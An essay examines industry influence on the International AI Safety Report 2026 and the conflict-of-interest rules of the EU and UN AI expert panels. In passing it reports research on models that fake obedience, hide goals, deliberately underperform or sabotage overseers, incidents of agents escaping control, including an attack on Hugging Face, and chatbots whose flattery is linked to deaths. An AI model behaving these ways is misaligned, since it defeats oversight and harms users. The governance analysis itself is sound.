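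Meanwhile, the White House was considering other ways to check the companies' claims. Scott Kupor, vice-chair of Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He suggested that private auditors could report to the companies' boards, while officials kept the ability to verify and enforce compliance.

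## The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report summarises for governments the published research on what advanced AI can do, how it might cause harm and how to reduce the risks. It does not involve new tests like those run by the British and American institutes. Officials who never read system cards may read this summary instead, so it matters whose research it includes.

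At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to develop a shared scientific account of the risks of AI. Britain, the host, asked Yoshua Bengio to lead the work, a few months after he testified to the US Senate beside Anthropic's chief executive. His team published an interim report in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition in January 2025 for a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

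The three editions share a chair and a basic method, and neither full edition recommends policies. The main change is that the 2026 edition omits several subjects the earlier editions covered, including bias and privacy. The team also changed. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera, who were listed directly after Bengio in 2025, advised on planning the 2026 edition and then became consultants. At least seven of the 2025 authors wrote for the 2026 edition too.

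### Who wrote and reviewed the 2026 edition

Outside specialists read early drafts of the chapters. The writers then combined the chapters and sent the draft to three groups: a panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a set of senior academic advisers, and representatives of industry and civil society. The writers used the comments "where appropriate". The panel gave only technical feedback, and Bengio had final responsibility for the report.

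| Role | Number | Affiliations given |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | University of Montreal, the research institute Mila, and LawZero |
| Writers | 33 | 18 at universities and public research institutes, 12 at think tanks and other research organisations, 1 at a British government research agency, 2 independent |
| Senior advisers | 24 | Mostly universities |
| Expert panel | 32 | Nominees of 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations |
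| Secretariat | 14 | 9 at the British AI Security Institute, 5 at Mila |
| Industry reviewers | 18 organisations | Include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI |
| Civil society reviewers | 30 organisations | Include the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND |
| Informal reviewers | 71 | None given |

None of the International AI Safety Report's 33 writers lists a lab as an employer. By this measure, the report has weaker ties to the labs than any body described so far.

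The United States is not among the 29 countries on the panel, so the American government had no nominee commenting on the draft, although Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all commented on it. If a company reviewer and the writers disagreed about an American model, no American official on the panel could say whose view the government's own tests supported.

Besides American labs, the list of industry reviewers includes LG AI Research and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Qhala from Kenya and Digital Umuganda from Rwanda. It has no Chinese lab, although the panel has a Chinese nominee and the references cite several Chinese models. Elon Musk's xAI is also absent.

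The list of reviewers does not cleanly separate industry from civil society. It puts NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology companies, under civil society. Five of the other civil society organizations on the list, including the Centre for the Governance of AI and SaferAI, employed people who were writing the report, so their comments may have been excellent but did not really come from outsiders.

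### Ties that a current affiliation leaves out

Some of the report's contributors used to work at AI companies, which a list of current employers does not show. Girish Sastry, one of the two independent writers, is a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of OpenAI's 2021 paper on its code-writing system, Codex. David Duvenaud, a professor at the University of Toronto, spent time at Anthropic and co-authored four of the papers that the report marks as industry-affiliated. Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser, worked at Google until 2023.

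These histories are not a reason to exclude anyone. Duvenaud's papers with Anthropic are about how models might deceive or sabotage the people overseeing them, and a writer who has run such experiments can judge them better than one who has only read about them. Hinton said he had left Google so he could speak about the dangers of AI. But readers would judge the word "independent" differently if they knew it described a former OpenAI employee, and a line on previous employers would take up little space.

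Researchers in this field also commonly work with lab staff. Bengio and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford are both co-authors of a paper on monitoring AI models' written reasoning, which carries the report's industry mark. Co-authoring a paper with lab staff doesn't make someone a lab employee, and a rule against it would have excluded many of the people best qualified to write the chapters.

The informal reviewers are harder to assess because the list gives only their names. They include James Manyika, a senior executive at Google; Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind; and Helen Toner and David Evan Harris, who both testified as former insiders at the Senate's 2024 hearing. Google DeepMind is also among the industry reviewers, so at least one lab could comment both officially and informally. The informal reviewers probably read only the parts on subjects they knew, but the list doesn't show which parts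 each of them read.

The International AI Safety Report doesn't list shareholdings or grants either. According to the British government, the 2025 edition followed "principles and procedures" that the chair and the panel had agreed, and a rule on conflicts of interest would belong there. The contributor list alone doesn't show what writers had to declare, or whether anyone had to stay out of a section because of a past job.

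Some conflicts of interest don't involve companies. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build a safer kind of AI, and the report cites his paper proposing that approach. The reputations of the most prominent contributors also depend partly on whether people take AI risks seriously. But the team included people who doubt the more dramatic predictions, such as Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, and Sayash Kapoor, one of the report's writers. The report also cites their essay "AI as Normal Technology".

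### "No industry or government influence"

The British government said on its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) that academics had written the report and that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". It then praised the "valuable input" from industry leaders and civil society during the review, and said that the chair and writers had considered all the feedback and included it where needed.

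These statements contradict each other if influence means any effect on the text, because input that the writers included had an effect. The government probably meant that no company or ministry could insist on a change. This would match the 2026 edition, whose writers jointly had "full discretion" over its content. The protection is valuable because a company that can comment but not veto has to persuade the writers. But the government claimed much more than the absence of a veto.

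The part about government is just as hard to defend. Britain commissioned the report and provided the secretariat, and governments nominated most of the panel. These arrangements are compatible with an honest scientific assessment, but they give governments several opportunities to influence it. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, the British minister Kanishka Narayan instead credited "strong collaboration" that included industry partners, which is a more believable description.

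To find out how much the companies changed the report, someone would need the draft, the comments and the writers' replies. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments, publishes these records for its own reports. A similar archive for the AI report would show whether a company's comment had corrected a number or softened a criticism. It would also protect the writers from unfair suspicion.

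The finished text gives some indirect evidence, at least for 2026. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes passages unfavorable to AI companies. The report's writers say that policymakers have limited information about how developers test for risks and how well their safeguards work, and they report an argument that developers' incentives are badly aligned with thorough risk assessment. They also point to a lack of evidence on how far companies are keeping their voluntary promises. If reviewers from five large American AI companies tried to get these passages removed, they evidently failed.

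I would therefore reject the government's statement as written, but I would not claim that companies captured the report. Nothing in the published text shows that a company prevailed against the evidence. Review comments may also give companies less influence than their control over what they publish. The writers can only summarise research that exists, so a company can keep an embarrassing test result out of the report by never releasing it.

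### Counting the companies' references

The 2026 edition marks each industry-affiliated reference with an asterisk, so readers can see how much of the evidence came from companies. Bengio and colleagues define a reference as industry-affiliated if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half its authors are affiliated with such a company.

The table covers the first 753 references, from the background chapter to the end of the section on loss of control. The reference list is not divided into sections, so the boundaries are inferred from the papers' titles.

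| Part of the report | References | Starred | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background, capabilities and forecasts | 281 | 92 | 33% |
| AI-generated content and crime | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Influence and manipulation | 106 | 15 | 14% |
| Cyberattacks | 86 | 28 | 33% |
| Biological and chemical risks | 74 | 13 | 18% |
| Reliability | 88 | 13 | 15% |
| Loss of control | 64 | 5 | 8% |
| Total | 753 | 170 | 23% |

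Companies therefore account for a little under a quarter of these references. The share is much higher at the start of the list, where 31 of the first 39 references have a star, because the writers were introducing current models and products and cited the firms that made them. Without those 39, the share falls to 139 out of 714, or 19%. The figures leave out the later material on jobs, human autonomy and risk management. The share could be higher in the risk management material, because companies' own safety policies are part of its subject.

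The writers number each source when they first cite it and reuse that number afterwards, so the figures by section count only new sources and may understate how much the later sections depend on company work. For example, Anthropic's papers on models that fake obedience or keep hidden goals through safety training first appear before the section on loss of control. If that section cites them again, its count does not change.

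The share of company sources is four times as high in the cyberattack section as in the section on loss of control. This is reasonable because when hackers misuse Claude or ChatGPT, almost nobody except Anthropic or OpenAI can see what they typed. Without company evidence, a summary of AI-assisted hacking would have to leave out many of the known cases.

The 28 starred sources on cyberattacks are also mixed. Eleven list Anthropic, Google or OpenAI as the publisher, and four list Microsoft or Amazon. Seven come from security companies such as CrowdStrike, Fortinet and Zscaler, which don't train leading models but sell protection against hackers, so they benefit commercially from alarming findings. The other six are research papers.

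One of the Anthropic sources is its report on the Chinese spying campaign. Three more describe the work of Logan Graham's Frontier Red Team. A legislator who heard Graham and then turned to the International AI Safety Report for a second opinion would have found some of the same evidence. But the report also cites independent material, including threat assessments from British, American and European government agencies and hacking tests designed at universities.

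By the report's own marking, companies supplied only five of the 64 new references in the section on loss of control, three from Google DeepMind and two from Anthropic. This low figure is more surprising, because critics sometimes treat fear of uncontrollable AI as a story that the labs tell about themselves. The report also cites papers that treat the fear as hype, and a paper from the British institute comparing research on scheming AI with the old attempts to teach apes language.

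The section still draws on a fairly small community. Bengio is the first author of four of the 64 papers, almost as many as carry a star. Four came from the British institute that hosts the secretariat. Staff of Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for labs, wrote or co-wrote five more, and one of its employees, Charlotte Stix, was in the writing group. These are sensible sources, since few other people run the experiments. But this pattern fits the House of Lords committee's warning about groupthink better than its warning about lobbying, and counting company papers will not detect groupthink.

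A star doesn't indicate a paper's position, either. A paper by Margaret Mitchell, who criticised the industry before the Senate in 2024, argues that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents. It has a star because she and her co-authors worked at Hugging Face.

### Mistakes in the stars

The marking is not reliable enough for precise comparisons. The clearest error involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that its makers described first in their own paper and then in the journal *Nature*. The report cites both versions but marks only the first with a star, though the same company produced the research.

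Other well-known company papers are missing their stars in the same way. They include Google's 2017 paper introducing the transformer, the design behind most modern language models; Google DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of molecules; and OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions. All three appeared in a journal or at an academic conference. Whoever assigned the stars seems to have checked the publisher and often overlooked the authors, although the report's definition covers both.

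That doesn't explain every omission. One unstarred paper on models that deliberately underperform names Anthropic as its publisher in the reference itself.

There are mistakes in the other direction too. Octo, a robot-control system, has a star although most of its authors were at universities. So does OpenScholar, a tool for searching research papers that came mainly from the University of Washington and a non-profit institute. The oddest starred paper is a survey about deepfakes by four researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, including Helen Margetts, a senior adviser to the report.

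A check limited to papers whose authors are easy to identify found at least 18 missing stars and four that should not be there. Correcting these errors would raise the total only slightly, from 170 to 184, or 24% of the 753 references. Some sections would change more. Starred references would rise from 13 to 15 for biological and chemical risks, and from five to eight for loss of control, where their share would go from one in thirteen to one in eight. A full check would probably find more errors of both kinds.

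The star's definition also doesn't cover who pays for a source. The biology references include two documents from the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded to represent the industry on safety. Neither has a star, because the Forum is not a for-profit company. The definition also leaves out contracted evaluators and academics with lab grants. A second symbol for work that labs funded, or that depended on their permission, would give readers more information than applying the star without errors.

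### Following one claim to its source

Some references matter far more than others, which a count doesn't show. Only 12 of the 753 are system cards or similar documents about a single model, and eight of those are in the opening list of models and products. But one of the most alarming claims in the 2026 edition depends on documents of this kind.

Bengio and colleagues report, as one of the previous year's main developments, that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards. The companies added the safeguards after testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The report's sentence on these releases does not identify who did the testing.

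The report's references on biology include Anthropic's explanation of why it had activated stricter protections, OpenAI's post on preparing for future capabilities in biology, and Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In each, the company was describing its own product and decisions.

Outsiders can check part of the claim. They can confirm that the companies announced new safeguards, and they can try to get past those safeguards on the released models, which could reveal that the filters are missing or useless.

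The finding about novices is harder to check because doing so requires a version of the model without its safeguards, which only the company can supply. The companies also have good reason to keep the most dangerous questions and answers secret. A government institute with special access could repeat some of the work, but an ordinary university biologist or the International AI Safety Report could not.

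Independent researchers have studied the problem in other ways. The report cites a test of practical virology knowledge that outsiders can run on public models, a paper whose title says that language models outperform experts on hard biology questions, and an earlier RAND study in which teams planned biological attacks with and without AI. These are useful checks on whether the companies' concern is plausible. But answering questions about a virus is easier than growing one, and older scholarship in the same list emphasises how much weapons work depends on hands-on skill that people struggle to learn from text.

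The meaning of "could not rule out" also depends on the company. Each lab decides how much help counts as meaningful and how much evidence it needs to rule that help out, so a cautious lab with a weak model could publish the same sentence as a careless lab with a dangerous one. A lab can also use the phrase without anyone having seen a novice succeed.

The claim is a sound account of what the companies did, and it was important enough to report, but it is weak evidence that AI can help an amateur make a weapon. A minister reading quickly could easily miss the difference. The problem is close to that of the imaginary committee whose ten witnesses all relied on one lab's experiment, although here there were several labs, which helps a little because their mistakes may differ. Naming the tester would have helped more, as the report does in the next item of the same list, where it attributes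 the evidence on hackers to "security analyses by AI companies".

The companies had some reason not to exaggerate the danger, because extra safeguards cost money and annoy legitimate customers, including biologists. But a warning that a model might be dangerous also signals to investors that it is powerful. Knowing these incentives isn't enough to tell whether the tests were good.

The report also draws on sources other than company documents for its claims about capabilities. The same summary states that AI agents can now reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. This finding appears to come from METR, which designs its own tasks, times human programmers on them, and can run much of its work on released models. Readers have more reason to trust that trend than the finding about novices, though both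 appear on the same page in the same confident tone.

A yearly report also goes out of date quickly. Computer Weekly reports that the February edition judged AI systems not yet capable of escaping human control and found too little evidence to determine when they might be. The Hugging Face attack and the British institute's July incident followed that summer. Neither disproves that conclusion, because people stopped the agents. Between editions, though, governments again rely on whoever ran the test. Officials who wanted to understand these incidents had to read accounts by OpenAI, METR and the British institute rather than the international assessment.

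### What the 2026 edition left out

The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and AI's effects on the environment. The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", which Bengio and colleagues define as those arising at the frontier of AI capabilities. In his foreword, Bengio says the change followed extensive consultation. His reasons are that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

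Computer Weekly noticed what this meant for bias. The 2025 edition had discussed discrimination in some detail and called a participatory approach, with a variety of perspectives, essential for reducing it. The later edition touches on the subject only briefly, by mentioning researchers who think technical fixes may distract from deeper problems such as the concentration of wealth and influence. (The magazine also lists the environment among the subjects of the 2026 edition, but the writers' own note on scope puts it among those they dropped.)

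Critics could reasonably object that the change brings the report closer to what the labs like to study, which Strauss and colleagues found to be mainly alignment and testing before release. People also already have complaints, and sometimes lawsuits, against AI companies over bias, privacy and copyright. Leaving these topics out shifts the assessment's focus from what the companies have already done toward what their future products might do.

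The stated reasons partly answer this objection. No single report can cover everything well, and governments can use plenty of other research on privacy and copyright. But uncertainty is a poor test of where a summary is needed. Governments also need summaries of problems that researchers understand fairly well, because they can often act on those now. Leaving a subject to another body only works if that body covers it with similar care.

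The Bletchley mandate can be used to support both the 2025 scope and the 2026 scope. Bengio and colleagues point out that the declaration issued after the summit emphasised frontier risks such as misuse, loss of control and cyberattacks. They acknowledge that it also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

The 2026 edition also covers subjects beyond those that labs prefer. It still discusses scams, sexual deepfakes, lost jobs and the possibility that people who rely on AI will think less for themselves. It has 106 new references on influence and manipulation, compared with 64 on loss of control. Several of these are harms from products already on sale, so the report is not confined to distant dangers.

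The British government is at least as plausible an influence as the industry. In February 2025, ministers renamed the institute that hosts the secretariat and announced that the institute would not focus on bias. Planning for the 2026 edition began that month, and the published edition dropped bias as a topic. The timing may be a coincidence, since the secretariat doesn't write the report and Bengio has given other reasons for the change. Publishing the consultation responses would show who asked for the narrower scope and whether anyone argued against it.

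## Expert panels of the European Union and the United Nations

The European Union and the United Nations each appointed a panel of AI experts in 2026, with rules meant to keep the experts independent of the industry. The EU's panel advises officials who can fine AI companies, and its rules exclude employees of those companies. The UN's panel summarises research for 193 governments, and its members may work for an AI company if they disclose this. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sits on the EU panel and co-chairs the UN panel.

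### The EU's ban on company staff

The EU's AI Act of 2024 provided for a scientific panel to help the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforce the law on general-purpose models. Article 68 requires the experts to be independent of any provider of AI systems or models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and the AI Office must "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest", according to the text on ai-act-law.eu.

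The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the panel up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. The Commission should pick between one and three nationals of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people apply. At least four fifths of the members must come from these countries. No member may have a job or contract with an AI provider "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

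The European Commission's advertisement for the posts, *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), worded the ban more strictly than the regulation does. Candidates could have no contractual relationship with a provider, either when they applied or during their term. Read literally, this would exclude a professor who pays for ChatGPT, since a subscription is a contract with OpenAI. The regulation's wording avoids that result, but someone still has to decide which contracts matter.

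The ban covers many companies besides the labs. An engineer at a firm that sells software for reading X-rays could not join, even if she had never worked on a general-purpose model. But the ban covers only current ties and has no waiting period, so a researcher could leave a lab the day before applying and return the day after the term ends. Panel members Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton both used to work at OpenAI.

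Candidates must declare any jobs, consultancies and unpaid posts they held in the past five years with organisations that have an interest in the panel's field. They must also declare seats on decision-making or scientific advisory bodies, research support that they or their institution received, current investments above a set value, and relevant ties of their spouses, parents and children. The Commission must publish these declarations of interests.

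This form is much better than the one Anthropic's Logan Graham filled in for the US House of Representatives, which had no question about shares. Its weakness is that the question on research support covers the candidate's whole institution, so most professors in large computer science departments probably have to answer yes. Readers therefore need the details to tell a large personal grant from a company's gift to another research group.

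Applications closed in September 2025, and the Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Eleven members are nationals of countries outside the favoured group, and the limit is 12. The Commission says that most members are academics and that the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The panel chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, as its chair.

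### How the EU panel can raise an alarm

The EU panel's most important power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that may endanger people across the EU. The panel can do this on its own initiative, but more than half its members must agree, which means at least 31 if all 60 seats are full. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, although the deadline moves if it asks for more information. The office can demand documents from the company, evaluate the model or order changes. It can also close the alert without acting, and the panel cannot overrule it.

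The panel can also ask for a company's documents. The member in charge of a task, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel and has to show that the task is impossible without the documents. The AI Office considers whether the request is proportionate, taking trade secrets into account, and can then prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company. Only the rapporteur and two other members may read the documents the company provides.

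These restrictions could make it difficult to issue an alert. Suppose the three members learn from a lab's documents that its new model can copy itself to other computers. They would need 28 colleagues to vote for an alert, and none of the 28 could read the evidence. This might not matter if the AI Office, which would already have the documents, acted on them itself. But an alert is most useful when the AI Office is reluctant to act, and then the three members would have to persuade their colleagues without breaking confidentiality.

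The Commission can also appoint individual panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they could learn more from doing so than from any document. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to run evaluations, demand technical documentation, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The AI Office doesn't have to rely on a lab's goodwill, as the British AI Security Institute does.

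It is less clear how far these powers reach before a model's release. The EU AI Act Newsletter summarises an argument that the Act covers a model's entire life, including early training, and that the AI Office therefore had a legal basis to seek some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos. But the argument applies only if Anthropic planned to offer the model in the EU. A lab that kept its best model for its own researchers would have a stronger case for refusing oversight, and an outside panel is least likely to know about such a model.

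The panel had first met by the end of July, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which people lost control of models, on whether humans can still monitor what models do, and on AI that improves itself. The Commission's notice does not name the incidents, but the meeting followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

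In early November 2026, the Commission's page on the panel listed no opinions, recommendations or alerts. The Commission can withhold documents that contain business secrets, so the panel may have done more than the page shows. With so little published, it is too early to say whether a panel without company staff gives better advice.

### The UN's disclosure rule

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, members must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. These rules do not bar employees of AI companies from joining.

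More than 2,600 people applied to join the UN's artificial intelligence panel. UN Secretary-General Guterres said in a statement that three UN bodies reviewed the applicants, and he then recommended 40. The General Assembly appointed all 40 on 12 February 2026 in a recorded vote requested by the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes how the rules came about. Developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed this. Countries agreed far more on the need to protect the panel from big technology companies. But they settled for a vague resolution that did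 not explain how the panel would get its rules of procedure. Member governments set these rules for the UN's climate panel, including its policy on conflicts of interest.

Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. The limit on nationality does not prevent this, since the four are French, German, Italian and Ethiopian, and both of the panel's Americans are university professors. The limit on affiliation stops any one company from dominating, but it would have allowed two people from each of five labs, or a quarter of the seats.

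Officials and journalists have nevertheless described the panel as if it had the EU's rule. CTV News quotes Guterres calling it "fully independent", and a Reuters story in The Standard, *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, describes its members as independent of any company. Several members draw a company salary, though they may still exercise independent judgment.

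### Members with company ties

The table counts the company ties listed in the short biographies on the United Nations' *Panel Members* page and compares them with the EU's rules. It leaves out Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair, who co-founded a news company.

| Tie | UN panel members | EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company employee | 5: Joëlle Barral (Google DeepMind), Maximilian Nickel (Meta), Girmaw Abebe Tadesse (Microsoft), Silvio Savarese (Salesforce), Andrei Neznamov (Sberbank) | Not allowed if the company provides AI systems or models |
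| Founder or chief executive | 6: Tuka Alhanai (Ghamut), Awa Bousso Dramé (CoastGIS), Vukosi Marivate (Lelapa AI), Román Orús (Multiverse Computing), Piotr Sankowski (MIM Solutions), Jian Wang (Alibaba Cloud) | Not allowed while working for a provider; past roles and large shareholdings go in the declaration |
| Company adviser | None mentioned | A current contract with a provider can disqualify; other advice goes in the declaration |
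| Recipient of company funds | 1: Marivate, whose university chair carries the name of the bank Absa | Research support goes in the declaration |
| None of these | 28 | Allowed, subject to the declaration |

Marivate appears twice, so 11 of the 39 members counted here have at least one of these ties. The ties vary widely. Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but has run a Chinese research laboratory since 2023, while Orús is still chief scientific officer of the company he co-founded. Sberbank is a Russian state-controlled bank that develops its own language models, so Neznamov's post also raises a question about independence from government.

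Only two members, Barral and Nickel, work for AI labs in the narrow sense, though Tadesse is a third if Microsoft counts. Nobody works for OpenAI or Anthropic, which supplied much of the evidence on dangerous capabilities that governments have heard. Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, and Tadesse runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and non-profits. Nickel leads alignment research at Meta, the work closest to the subjects that dominate safety testing. The UN has therefore accepted conflicts of interest without gaining many people likely to know what the most capable unreleased models can do.

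The biographies are also too short to replace declarations of interest. Haitao Song's biography does not name his employer, though newpages.asia's *UN appoints AI scientific panel members, 2 Chinese scientists selected* identifies him as president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. Leslie Teo, who leads the development of a Southeast Asian language model at AI Singapore, sits on "multiple boards" that his biography does not name. The UN's FAQ describes a duty to disclose but includes no commitment to publish the disclosures. Readers can only allow for a bias they know about, so the case for admitting company staff depends on publishing the disclosures.

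The EU column gives rules instead of counts because the Commission's list includes members' names and nationalities but leaves their employers to the biographies and declarations published with it. Several employers have announced appointments. The University of Cambridge has two members besides Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, according to CAIS (2026). ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, says ten of the 60 members belong to it.

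Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor on the Commission's list of panel members, is also the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, which makes him unusually close to the regulator. The EU's rules require members to be independent of AI providers but not of the Commission. His two roles give him no reason to favour a lab, but they could make it awkward for him to support an alert that the AI Office did not want.

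### A borderline case

The two sets of rules have much in common when a tie is indirect, as in the case of Charlotte Stix, an Austrian member of the EU panel. She works for the evaluator Apollo Research, and Apollo co-founder Marius Hobbhahn is also on the panel.

Under the EU's rules, Stix's eligibility depends first on whether her employer, Apollo, is an AI provider. Evaluating other organisations' models doesn't make Apollo a provider, though selling an AI system of its own would. The rules also include a ban on contracts. If a lab hires Apollo to test a model, the contract is between the two organisations, not with Stix personally. She is therefore eligible on a literal reading of the rules, even though losing the lab's business could hurt Apollo.

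Stix still has to declare her job at Apollo and any support that her research organisation received, including "non-monetary support". Free access to an unreleased model might well count. A fee for testing a model is harder to classify, since it pays for a service. The Commission must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, so it could keep her off a case about a model that Apollo had tested.

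The UN's rules would be simpler to apply to Stix. The panel has one other Austrian and nobody else from Apollo, so she would be within the limits on nationality and affiliation. She would have to disclose her job and could then take part. She qualifies under both the EU and UN systems, which rely mainly on disclosure as a safeguard. The EU's strict ban does not cover contracted evaluators who depend on labs for access.

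Evaluators can also have an interest in stricter rules. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) urge governments to prepare for AI systems that escape human control, and offer tools to help them. They may be right, but more compulsory testing would mean more work for organisations like Apollo. But Stix's colleagues have seen unreleased models fail, which few professors have. The Commission was probably right to appoint her, provided she stays out of cases involving Apollo's clients.

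The EU's rule treats other people more harshly. Savarese would be ineligible because he is Salesforce's chief scientist, although he is also a Stanford professor and Salesforce is not one of the labs that worry governments most. If LawZero, the non-profit Bengio co-leads, released a model in the EU, even he might have to give up either that job or his seat on the panel, because the AI Act's definition of a provider includes non-profits and covers models that are free to use.

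### Exclusion or disclosure

Before the EU panel existed, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties argued to the Commission that experts with conflicts of interest should be excluded from it. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), its researchers wrote that AI companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They thought that conflicts of interest in such an environment had to be eliminated because they could not be managed.

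The letter's most practical argument was that a company can challenge a decision in court by showing that the experts behind it were not impartial. It cited a pharmaceuticals case from that March as an example. If a Google employee helped write an alert about an OpenAI model, OpenAI's lawyers would have obvious grounds for a challenge. The Google employee would also be judging a competitor and might see its secrets. These problems are serious for a body that can trigger an investigation, but they matter less for the UN panel, which has no enforcement role.

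The letter is less convincing about the supply of impartial experts. The ICCL expected the Commission to find excellent, impartial academics easily, since European governments fund so many of them. The Commission did fill all 60 seats. But the ICCL also complained about company money in universities, which makes its claim doubtful, and the letter does not explain how academics would learn about unreleased models. Banning company employees also does not address most of that money, because the EU panel's members only have to declare research support.

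One argument for disclosing company ties rather than excluding company staff is that companies employ so many of the people who understand the technology. In countries with few AI researchers, exclusion might leave hardly anyone to choose from, which is a problem for a panel that has to represent the world. Company scientists can also correct mistakes about how models work. The UN panel's first product shows little evidence that its company members softened the text.

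The panel's preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, four months after the panel first met. Its central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. It also linked chatbots that flatter their users to mental health crises, including deaths, as The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports. Ressa summed up the report's conclusions by saying, "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." An AI company would not have chosen that message, but Bengio had argued much the same before he joined the panel, so the report gives little evidence of how a less sceptical chair would have handled the company members.

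Ressa also said that the panel took a cautious approach and included only findings with broad scientific consensus. This makes it hard for five company employees to insert a claim that suits their industry, but it could make it easier for them to keep a claim out if they were willing to dispute it. The larger drawback is that consensus takes time and requires many people to have seen the evidence. New results about an unreleased model will seldom qualify, so the panel may not be able to use the knowledge that is supposed to justify admitting company staff.

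That justification has a more basic problem. Labs generally require employees to keep unreleased results confidential, and serving on a UN panel does not remove that obligation. An employee can contribute judgment and experience, but needs the employer's approval to share unreleased results. A lab could use this power to control what the panel learns, by approving the release of reassuring results and withholding the others.

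A panel can also hear from company scientists without making them members. The UN panel may consult outside experts informally. The EU panel can hold hearings with interested parties if at least three members ask for one, and the Commission must publish the participants and conclusions. Industry also has seats on a separate Advisory Forum, which the Commission appointed at the same time, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The ICCL had suggested putting experts with conflicts of interest on the forum. Labs can also reach the Commission by other routes, for example by helping to draft the EU's code of practice.

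Exclusion therefore does the EU panel little harm, provided that the AI Office uses its legal powers to get the missing information. The AI Office was adding 38 staff when enforcement began, could interview company employees during investigations and had opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to WSOC-TV's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. But 38 is a small number of people to monitor companies from OpenAI to DeepSeek. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot models that might evade human control. METR needs the labs' cooperation for some of its research, so the Commission, like the panel, relies partly on people whose work depends on the companies.

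The UN panel has no comparable way to fill the gap. The FAQ describes its job as synthesising existing research and mentions no right to obtain information from companies. The panel has warned that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. Until its next annual report, due in May 2027, it can use what companies publish, what they volunteer and what bodies such as the British institute find out. Replacing its five company employees with professors would not change that. The panel could deal with much of the conflict of interest, with almost no effort, by publishing every member's declaration and keeping company employees from drafting passages about their employers' products.

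## Company safety frameworks written into law

Labs have also given governments ready-made rules through their frontier safety frameworks, which tie a lab's safeguards to the dangerous capabilities it finds in its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. By the end of 2025, the EU's code of practice and laws in California and New York all called for similar frameworks. The company documents and the legal texts are public, so anyone can compare them.

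### An evaluator's idea

The labs had outside help in developing their frameworks. Anthropic (2023) wrote that it had designed its Responsible Scaling Policy in the spirit of a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing. When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" that framework. Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, and ARC Evals, now called METR, were outsiders, but they knew the labs well, and METR depended on the labs for access.

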